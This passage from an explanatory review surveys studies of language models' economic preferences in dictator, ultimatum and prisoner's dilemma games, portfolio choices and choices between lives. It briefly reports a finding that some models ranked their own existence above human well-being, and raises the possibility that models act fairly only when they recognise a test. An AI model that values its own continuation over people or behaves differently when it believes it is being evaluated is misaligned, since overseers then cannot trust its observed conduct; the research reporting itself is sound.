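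Horton and colleagues' results are good evidence that models of that generation could follow some simple social preferences, including the one for joint income. But the three preferences they tested didn't include pure altruism, the preference GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had the most trouble following.

### Altruism as a character

Phelps and Russell tested altruism by giving the model a kind of person to play instead of a rule to follow. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo one of twelve roles, three each for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness, or one of three control prompts. The altruists were a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and an environmentalist who protects the planet "even at personal cost". The competitive roles included an athlete who wants to win no matter what, which comes close to spite. None of the roles mentioned payoffs, so that the same role could be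 used in different games.

Phelps and Russell's design addresses some weaknesses of Fan and colleagues' experiment. They used three versions of each preference and varied the order and names of the options, the partner's pronoun, the use of capital letters and whether the model had to explain itself. They drew 30 random combinations of these features for each version, or 90 for each preference. They found that the model could to some extent translate the assigned preferences into suitable choices, especially in the dictator game, and reported evidence of altruistic behaviour in the later version of the model.

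However, the instructions for the dictator game included the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself." To play the philanthropist, a model had to set this aside and follow a later instruction to act consistently with its role. A selfish choice under an altruistic role might therefore have come from following the rules of the game. Under the selfish roles, a model could have made the right choices without using the role at all.

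Roles also make it harder to say what the right choice is. A player who wants to maximise the other player's income should give away everything, but a compassionate social worker might reasonably keep half. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which ask a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker to divide $100, have the same problem. They differ by a single word, so comparing them is a good way to test whether that word has an effect, once chance is ruled out. But a generous person could give $30, $50 or $100, so the amount alone can't show whether the model has followed the preference exactly.

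*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports that prompts for altruism or selflessness strongly affected models' choices in the ultimatum game, which is like the dictator game except that the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Under these prompts, the models began to accept offers of only 10 tokens. An altruist would accept because rejecting the offer would cost the other player money, but a completely selfish player would also accept because 10 tokens are better than none. The result therefore can't show whether the prompts made the models value the other player's payoff or only removed their aversion to unfair offers.

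Wording matters in these games even when the preference stays the same. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gave newer models the task descriptions from experiments with people, warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect models' decisions. A convincing test of an uncommon preference would therefore need to state the preference as a precise rule, as Fan and colleagues did, and try several versions of the surrounding text, as Phelps and Russell did.

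### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Fan and colleagues' four-preference test on models released in 2025 or 2026. No dictator-game experiment appears to have assigned a model either strict spite or the wish to end up with as little money as possible. Given GPT-4's score in 2023, it would be unsafe to assume that current models fail such tests, but nobody seems to have shown that they pass.

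The closest recent work uses other games. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, assigned 24 preference profiles to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are current models but small enough for the team to run on their own machines. Apart from a scaling factor, they described each preference with this formula:

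U = m × [(1 − a) × x + a × y] − e × |x − y| + n × E

As before, x is the model's own payoff and y is the other player's. E is the benefit or harm to the environment. The weights m, e and n are for money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The number a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the other player's payoff. It works like the weight w in Fehr and Charness's formula, but it can be exactly 1, as pure altruism requires. A negative e describes someone who likes a gap between the players' payoffs, whoever is ahead.

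The models received these preferences in ordinary words and then played three games, each lasting up to five rounds. In one, a public goods game, both players receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. A selfish player contributes nothing, because they lose 0.6 tokens for each one they contribute. A pure altruist contributes all 10. A player who enjoys inequality contributes nothing when ahead but, unlike a spiteful player, contributes everything when far behind in order to fall even further back.

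The joint-income player also contributes all 10 in this example, because each token raises the total by 0.2. One situation is therefore not enough to tell this player from the altruist. Abels and colleagues used 500 situations per game, with different starting amounts, rates of return, environmental stakes and numbers of rounds. The other player followed a fixed rule, which the model was given. Each model played 100 of the situations ten times and the other 400 once, for a total of 1,400 plays per game under each profile.

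Abels and colleagues also treated errors differently from Fan and colleagues, who counted any wrong choice as a failure to follow the preference. A low contribution may mean that the model gives little weight to the other player, or that it made an error, such as ignoring later rounds, repeating its previous move or making a random slip. Abels and colleagues jointly estimated the weights in the formula and the tendency to make each kind of error, looking for the combination that best explained all the choices.

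The estimated preferences broadly matched the assigned ones, though discrepancies varied with the model, the game and the part of the preference. This is encouraging for assigning unusual preferences, since six of the 24 profiles gave all the weight on money to the other player's payoff and eight rewarded inequality. But a broad match across all the profiles doesn't show that the models followed the rare ones as closely as the ordinary ones.

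Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of simpler choices, including Kerschbamer's test and other divisions of money between two people. Preferences estimated from these choices didn't consistently predict the same models' choices in the three games, though estimates from one game predicted choices in the others with some success. A model could therefore choose like an altruist from a menu of payoffs but not when playing a game over several rounds.

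## What models prefer when no preference is assigned

When GPT-3 chose selfishly under an altruistic instruction in the 2023 experiment, it may have applied the instruction incorrectly or simply followed its default preference. To tell which, a researcher must find out what that default is.

A model given no preference might by default choose like a typical person, because it learned from what people have written, or like the self-interested agent in economics textbooks, because it learned from those too. It might also choose like the considerate assistant it became in post-training. These defaults often lead to the same choice, but they differ in the dictator game, where people give about 20 per cent on average, the textbook agent gives nothing, and a considerate assistant would probably offer half.

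### Reading a preference from a model's scores

Buchanan and Foster point out that researchers can study a language model's default preferences more directly than a person's. Economists often use a random utility model, which assumes that a person gives each option a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, then picks the option with the highest total. Researchers can't observe either part in people. In a language model, the scores for possible tokens can serve as the fixed part, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published weights) can read them.

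The match is exact if the random part, ε, follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. For this distribution, the chance that a draw falls below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Give each token a total of:

scoreᵢ + T × εᵢ

Here T is the temperature. Token i beats a rival j whenever εⱼ is below εᵢ + (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) / T. Writing t for exp(−εᵢ), the chance that token i beats all its rivals at once is exp(−t × S), where:

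S = the sum of exp((scoreⱼ − scoreᵢ) / T) over all rivals j

Averaging this over the possible values of t gives 1 / (1 + S). Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(scoreᵢ / T) turns it into the formula language models use to pick a token.

This result is arithmetic and would hold for any scores. After the words "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has the highest "utility" in the same sense, but this doesn't show that the model wants Paris. The scores within a single prompt also rank the options completely and transitively, as any list of numbers would. Whether the scores express a preference depends on whether they stay consistent across prompts, which researchers have to test.

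### Twelve cautious investors

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two financial portfolios and reply with only "A" or "B". The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, but didn't specify how much risk to accept. Seven of the models were open-weight, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had to question these five repeatedly because their scores were hidden. Several of the twelve models were already old when tested, and none was among the strongest.

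The researchers summarised each model's choices with one number, β, in this formula:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. (This β is unrelated to the one in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.) A chooser with a β of 0 looks only at the expected return, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

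Suppose portfolio A returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and portfolio B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.0031, A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 6.9. With Ministral's β of 0.0114, A is worth 3.0 and B is worth −1.4. The two portfolios are worth the same at a β of about 0.0054. Someone who delegated this decision without mentioning risk would therefore get B from Qwen and A from Ministral.

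The wording of the prompt might also change the portfolio they get. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other prompts. One was compact and listed the figures without conversational phrasing, and the other used more neutral words, such as "select" instead of "choose".

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact | β, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
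| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Every estimate is positive, so the models remain risk-averse when the wording changes, though Llama 3.1 8B only barely. How risk-averse they are is much less stable. Ministral is no longer the most cautious model, and Llama 3.1 8B goes from quite cautious to almost indifferent to risk. For Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, the formula's ranking of the two portfolios above depends on the wording. For Gemma 4 and the Qwen models, it favours B whichever wording is used.

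We can't tell from a model's risk aversion which of the three defaults it has. A risk-averse model doesn't care only about the average payoff, but economists consider risk-averse investors just as rational as those who do. Most people are cautious with their savings, and a responsible assistant would also advise caution. Buchanan and Foster didn't give people the same menus, so we don't know whether the models were as cautious as a typical person or more cautious.

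### Which consistency tests the models failed

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices followed the rules of a stable preference. In the easiest test, all twelve models always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their preferences also changed smoothly as a portfolio gradually improved. The preferences were almost always transitive, although Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices formed a consistent order in only 86 per cent of the relevant cases.

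The models did much worse on a test where both options were the same portfolio. They should have picked A and B equally often, but most strongly favoured one label. To stop this from distorting the other results, the researchers presented each menu in both orders and averaged the scores. For example, if a portfolio leads by 3 when listed first and by 1 when listed second, its real lead is 2, and its position adds or subtracts 1.

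The results in their appendix show that this bias also affects choices between different portfolios, although they argue that it affects only choices between identical ones and so has no economic consequences. When the seven open-weight models faced ordinary trade-offs between risk and return, they picked the same label in both orders 14 per cent of the time, so their choice of portfolio changed with the order. This rose to 42 per cent when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own formula, and it never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects. Position therefore matters most in close decisions, which are also the decisions that depend most on the chooser's preference.

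The models also failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B in return and in risk. This shouldn't change how strongly a chooser favours A over B, but it did in every model. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 averaged 0.12, GPT-4o 0.30, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.50 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.92. For a single menu, a score of 0.12 means the odds of choosing A over B changed by a factor of about 15.

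Llama's good score is less impressive than it looks because the test measures changes in the odds, and Llama's odds hardly respond to anything. An improvement in a portfolio moves Gemma 4's scores almost forty times as much as Llama's. A model with weak preferences will do well on this test because it has little to change. Gemma 4's odds shift a lot, but its favourite often stays in first place, so its ranking can be stable even when the strength of its preference changes.

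### Half for the other player

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, studies how ten open-weight models divide money. In its version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot and keeps the whole pot if B refuses. A selfish Player A should therefore offer nothing, as in the ordinary game.

The researchers described the game in three ways: the model advised Player A, took the role of Player A, or played with the prompt's writer, who addressed it directly. The researchers estimated that the models offered the following average shares when the prompt didn't require an explanation.

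| Model | Advising A | Playing A | Playing against the prompt's writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |

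Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour nearly equal splits. Eight of the ten models do so when they play Player A, offering about twice what people give on average. But when they advise Player A, five of the ten recommend keeping almost everything. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, advises an offer of 1 per cent but offers 44 per cent when playing Player A itself.

A helpful assistant might do this because an adviser serves the person who asked, while a player has to answer for their own behaviour. Cook and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, since it rewards answers that people find agreeable. But if post-training just made models please their users, they should be most generous when the user is the other player. Both Mistral Small models gave less in that case than when they played Player A against a stranger. The role of post-training remains a guess, because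 the researchers didn't compare the models with versions that lacked it.

Explanations from two models suggest that their choices drew partly on the more famous ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. This would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, but here a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. Gemma 3, which offered nothing, made a similar mistake, describing its offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Written explanations don't always reflect what produced a choice, but these make it risky to treat every even split as a sign of fairness.

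Cook and colleagues also used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to estimate how strongly each model disliked being ahead. For eight of the models, the weight on being ahead was between about 1.5 and 3.7, whereas estimates for people are usually below 0.5. Maverick's was about 0.2, and Gemma 3's answers never varied enough to produce an estimate. A weight above 1 implies that a model would throw money away to reduce its lead, but nobody tested this. Any weight above 0.5 makes an even split the best offer, so a weight slightly above 0.5 can predict much the same offers as a larger weight combined with more random variation. The results are therefore good evidence that these eight models were more averse to being ahead than most people, but weak evidence of how much more.

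### The same game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues tested how much the even splits depended on context by changing the game's story but not its payoffs. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. A 50 per cent discount is equivalent to offering half the pot, and no discount is equivalent to keeping everything.

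The models' offers moved towards zero as the stories became more anonymous and technical. Both Llama 4 models consistently offered nothing in the currency versions, although Scout had offered almost half when the task was about sharing a pot. Cook and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the new stories worked partly by steering models away from the academic literature on bargaining games.

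The new story changes what a fair person would do. Few people think that a trader owes half of a position to an institutional buyer, even if they would happily share a windfall with a stranger. A person following an ordinary social norm would therefore make the same switch as the models, though the models could instead be selfish underneath and act fairly only when they recognise a test of fairness. The experiment shows that payoffs alone don't determine the models' defaults, so a formula that contains only payoffs can't fully describe them.

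Describing a person to the model had less effect than changing the story. Cook and colleagues gave the models profiles of 60 fictional Americans, with details such as age, job and home town, and collected about 25,000 choices from each of seven models. The profile explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 per cent in any other model's. Gemma 3 was more generous with a profile than without one, but more selfish when the person had studied business, education or a technical subject. The profiles didn't include these people's feelings about sharing, so they gave the other models little basis for changing their offers.

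The researchers could also change a model's default preference by altering its internal signals. They recorded how these signals differed between prompts that called the model "rationally optimizing" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable", then used that difference to shift the signals while the model played. Shifting them towards "rationally optimizing" moved offers towards zero, and shifting them towards "fair and equitable" moved offers towards half. With a large enough shift, even Gemma 3 made fair offers.

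### Choosing between lives

The best evidence that a model can choose like a typical person comes from choices between whole lives. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short biographies of fictional people and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of these biographies to about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They tested the model before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned those results in training.

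Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and 68 per cent when it reasoned first (0.36). GPT-5.4's choices therefore predict a person's choices better than another person's choices do.

To get this result, GPT-5.4 only has to know what most people would choose, so the result doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first life in a pair and 20 per cent prefer the second. Two randomly chosen people will agree 68 per cent of the time, because both are in the majority 64 per cent of the time and both in the minority 4 per cent of the time. Someone who always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80 per cent of the time.

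People also answer inconsistently. When shown the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that people answered as if at random in 30 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 9 per cent, or 6 per cent with reasoning. After correcting for this randomness, they estimated that the model picked the majority's true favourite 86 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent with reasoning. These estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

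The match extended to some of the trade-offs behind the choices. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45 per cent more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work about 31 per cent less. Neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, the model predicted people's choices better, but it valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as they did, a statistically significant difference.

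Two things count against treating this as GPT-5.4's plain default. The prompt included the line "You are an adult American, over 18 years old", which assigns a persona, although a very ordinary one. The order of the stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

Abdel Haq and colleagues briefly report the result most relevant to uncommon preferences. They repeated the test after telling the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, altruism, money, longevity and similar subjects. GPT-5.4 was good at choosing for the majority, but neither version meaningfully improved its results, even though the extra information might have identified people in the minority. The questions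 may have been too general to predict choices between particular lives, but this is also what we would expect if the model uses the typical person's preferences when it should be choosing for an unusual person.

### When models expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite in an earlier study, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They asked models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human decisions about gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, all of which developers have since replaced.

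Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted people would choose between gambles more rationally than they did. When it wrote out its reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff, and 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose as a participant, its choices still had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. When they asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

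Without written reasoning, the models followed neither pattern well. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions correlated at 0.41 with the highest average payoff, and in some cases it seemed to ignore the probabilities. A model's default can therefore depend on whether it reasons before it answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn from edited writing, which contains fewer mistakes than real life. People seem to share the models' assumption that others choose rationally. In a second task, models and people inferred what someone liked from the set of objects that person chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were consistent with the chooser acting rationally. So a model that expects people to be rational may have learned accurately how people think about each other, even though it predicts their choices badly.

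The age of the models might explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better with life stories, but probably not entirely, since Abdel Haq and colleagues got broadly similar results from GPT-4.1 and o3, two older OpenAI models. The type of question may matter more. A gamble comes with numbers and a well-known method for combining them, and a model that reasons will tend to use it. No such method exists for comparing a folk musician who dies at 73 with a married pastor who dies at 79, so the model has to rely on what people have written about good and bad lives.

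But reasoning doesn't always lead models to choose the highest average payoff. When Buchanan and Foster let four of their smaller models write an explanation before choosing a portfolio, all four remained risk-averse, though two became less cautious and two became more cautious. The wording of the task may again be the reason, since a question about an annual investment resembles a request for financial advice, while one about winning $5 or $10 resembles a probability exercise.

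### Whether defaults are preferences at all

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have developed coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models grow. They reject the view that a model has no preferences of its own and merely produces whatever text usually follows a prompt. One could argue for that view if a model acts like a fair-minded person in one task and a profit-maximising trader in the next.

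Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models to choose which of two events they would prefer. The 500 events form almost 125,000 possible pairs, so the researchers used a method that selected the most informative ones. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

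To turn the answers into utilities, they used another random utility model. Each event has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and the probability of preferring event x to event y is:

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a spread of 1, the model should prefer x about 76 per cent of the time. If one set of averages and spreads predicts the answers to pairs that weren't used to estimate it, the answers follow a common ranking.

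The larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed an intransitive cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. This is good evidence that the answers were far from arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues also report some disturbing rankings, including cases where models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

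A model that always answers "A" will favour each event half of the time once the two orders are combined, so the method records it as indifferent. But a habit of picking the first option, unlike indifference, is not a preference. This weakness is unlikely to explain the results for the largest models, which gave more consistent answers when the presentation changed. It may affect close comparisons, where Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered most.

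It is also unclear whose preferences the rankings represent. Mazeika and colleagues take coherence as evidence that models do more than repeat opinions from their training. But a model that imitated what most people prefer would also give coherent answers, because some things are widely considered better than others. GPT-5.4's choices between lives were much more consistent than any individual's, and the best explanation is that the model was following the majority.

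Another problem is that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences. The models chose between events, but their choices had no consequences. People who say relationships matter more to them than income still take better-paid jobs that leave them less time with their families. A model's stated ranking would be a preference in a stronger sense if it also predicted what the model did when it had to give something up, or how much effort it put into tasks it had ranked highly.

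Results from multi-step tasks are less encouraging. Cook and colleagues had models play an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and a series of job offers. The worker can accept an offer and earn that wage permanently, or wait for a better one. The researchers told the model to maximise its lifetime income and gave it the daily chance of dying, but did not specify how much to value future income against present income. They hoped to infer the model's patience from the lowest wage it would accept.

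A worker who accepts a wage below the benefit would be better off refusing every offer, however patient they are. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted such a wage. Larger models made this mistake less often, but the two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning made it more often than the ordinary version. The researchers found that a stable preference explained these choices less well than it explained the divisions of money, and that the models' patience was more sensitive to the details of the problem. This resembles the gap that Abels and colleagues found between simple menus and longer games.

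Whether these patterns count as preferences depends partly on how stable a preference has to be. People's choices also change with the wording of a question, and only 74 per cent of their repeated choices between lives stayed the same. By that standard, GPT-5.4 has a more stable preference between two lives than most people do. Mistral Small 3.1's pattern in sharing money is harder to call a preference, because its offer rises from almost nothing when it is an adviser to almost half when it is a player.

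Because of this instability, researchers testing an assigned preference can't assume that a model's default from another study, or even from the same game described differently, applies to their own prompt. They need to run their own prompt with only the assigned preference removed. If Mistral Small 3.1 offered nothing after being told to act selfishly, that would be strong evidence that it had followed the instruction when it was Player A, but almost no evidence when it was Player A's adviser.

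## Familiar games with changed payoffs

An uncommon preference can make a model's usual choice in a familiar game wrong. Researchers can get the same effect by changing the game's payoffs instead of the preference.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how closely related the two methods are. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they earn these points:

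| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A selfish player 1 should defect, which pays 5 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. A player 1 who wants the highest joint income should cooperate, which makes the total 6 instead of 5 if player 2 cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if player 2 defects. If a new game paid player 1 the amounts in the last column, a selfish player 1 would rank the outcomes exactly as the joint-income player did in the old game, and should also cooperate.

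A model assigned an uncommon preference has to adopt a new goal and work out what each outcome is worth under it. In a familiar game with changed payoffs, the model can keep an ordinary goal and only has to use the new payoffs. If it fails while pursuing an ordinary goal, the rarity of the goal can't be the reason. It may have repeated the usual answer to the original game or been unable to work out the new one.

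### When rejecting an offer pays

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposed using novel games to tell these possibilities apart. In August, Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) put this proposal into practice with SILICA, a set of tests that compares results from groups of language models with published results from people.

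One of its games is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. In the ordinary version, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. The changed version gives the responder 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who cares only about their own points should reject any offer below 40 and be indifferent at exactly 40.

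Most offers can't show whether a model is following the new payoffs or the human pattern, because both imply rejecting 20 and accepting 45. Only offers between about 30 and 40 distinguish the two. At first the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore chose nine offers in advance (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50) and put each one to the responders twenty times in both versions.

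R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, did best. It was the only one of the twelve models trained to reason. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The table shows how six other models responded. A threshold appears to be the highest offer that a model rejects, judging by Bin Tareaf's description of Qwen3-32B, which rejected 30 and accepted 33. The last column, calculated from the thresholds, gives the points a responder would lose if it received each of the nine offers once and followed its threshold exactly.

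| Model | Threshold, ordinary game | Threshold, rejection pays 40 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None | 85 |

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B rejected offers too rarely and erratically in the changed game to have a threshold. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected almost everything in the ordinary game, where accepting always earned more points.

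Bin Tareaf concludes that only R1-Distill put its threshold where the payoffs require, and that Qwen2.5-7B moved its threshold only part of the way there. This may underrate Qwen2.5-7B, since accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 both yield 40. Whether its choices were as good as R1-Distill's depends on how reliably it rejected lower offers, which the threshold alone doesn't show.

Mistral's result shows why the ordinary game is needed for comparison. Its threshold in the changed game was nearly right, but Mistral rejected less than in the ordinary game even though rejecting had become more attractive. A simple score can hide such an error. A model that rejected every offer would be right about six of the nine, or 67 per cent. The median model scored 61 per cent and R1-Distill 98 per cent.

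### A remembered threshold or concern for the proposer

Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because its threshold of 30 is close to the human one. But this interpretation assumes the model was trying to maximise its points. The article doesn't quote the prompts or say whether they gave the models that goal. If they didn't, the models could have acted on their default preferences, and many models are considerate by default.

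Even a little concern for the proposer would explain the choices of Qwen3-32B. Suppose a responder gives the proposer's payoff a weight of 0.1 and their own a weight of 0.9. Suppose also that the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the ordinary game, although the article doesn't specify this. Rejecting is then worth 0.9 × 40, or 36. The offers are worth:

- Offer of 30: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34, so the responder rejects it.
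- Offer of 33: 0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 67 = 36.4, so the responder accepts it.

This is where Qwen3-32B's threshold was. Any weight between about 0.095 and 0.125 gives the same threshold. A responder like this would also accept every offer in the ordinary game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, which would explain why Qwen3-32B had no threshold there. The memory explanation fits this less well, because people refuse low offers in the ordinary game, and a model repeating that finding should have refused them there too.

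With a weight above 0.25, a responder would accept even 10 points, as Qwen3-8B did. A responder who wanted the highest total would also accept, because the players would share 100 points instead of 40. Qwen3-8B's other choices give mixed support to this reading. It always cooperated in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and gave everything it had to a common pool in another game, but as a proposer it offered only 22 points on average.

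SILICA includes a self-interested persona that could have helped settle the question. With this persona, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 went from always cooperating to never cooperating in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B can therefore choose selfishly when told to, and might have rejected the 10 points in the changed ultimatum game with the same persona. But Bin Tareaf changed only one feature of the ordinary game's prompt at a time, so no model received both the selfish persona and the new payoffs.

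The persona also had an effect that selfishness doesn't obviously explain. In the naming game, 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs, and each copy proposes one of ten names. The group has formed a convention once nearly all pairs choose the same name. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under the ordinary prompt and always did under the selfish persona. Other small changes had effects about as large. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points, and listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

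### Better evidence of a remembered script

Some results from SILICA's other games are harder to explain by a preference. One version of the prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds and pays each player more for cooperating in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game because the other player can no longer retaliate, but in this version defecting only lost points. Kindness can't explain the late defections, and a wish to harm the other player should have shown up earlier, since the payoffs were the same in every round. Three of ten models defected in the last round without an incentive to do so.

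The naming game may be another example. Bin Tareaf rewarded players for choosing different names, but this did not reverse the models' tendency to agree on one. Bin Tareaf treats this as evidence that the tendency is robust, but it also suggests that the models kept matching when matching was no longer rewarded. If both players were rewarded for a mismatch, neither a selfish player nor an altruist had any reason to match.

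The naming game also shows that a feature of the prompt can easily look like memory. Six models formed a convention after 50 interactions, as early as the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were retrieving an answer instead of negotiating one. However, every copy of a model had seen the ten names in the same order. When each copy got its own order, the five models with complete records still settled on a common name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. Some models could identify the famous experiment behind a game when asked, but this didn't predict how they played it.

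The study is a single-author preprint, and no independent analyst has checked the code, although Bin Tareaf has published it with the complete transcripts. The twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and several date from 2024 or earlier. Bin Tareaf also switched off the Qwen3 models' ability to reason before answering. We therefore don't know whether Qwen3-32B would have chosen 37 as its threshold if it had been allowed to reason, or how a frontier model would have done. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning helps, but it is only one model and completed only part of the tests. It may also have succeeded because it was more selfish than the others. Its own offers averaged 20 points, the lowest of the twelve.

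### Copying what other people choose

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested more directly whether models follow people's choices rather than stated values. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both since replaced, that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same, but that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

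The models then stated their own preferences between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, so it was always worth 10. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 of one currency. When it was 10, the same value as the lottery, the models took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5 per cent of runs. When it was 5, half the lottery's value, they still did so in 17 per cent of runs.

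The models had no assigned goal in these runs. A preference for Tenits is harmless when the amounts are equal, and the models might have suspected that people had a good reason to prefer it. Only the choices that reduced the payoff look like mistakes, and they became rarer as the loss grew. The models seem to have been influenced by both the popular choice and the payoffs.

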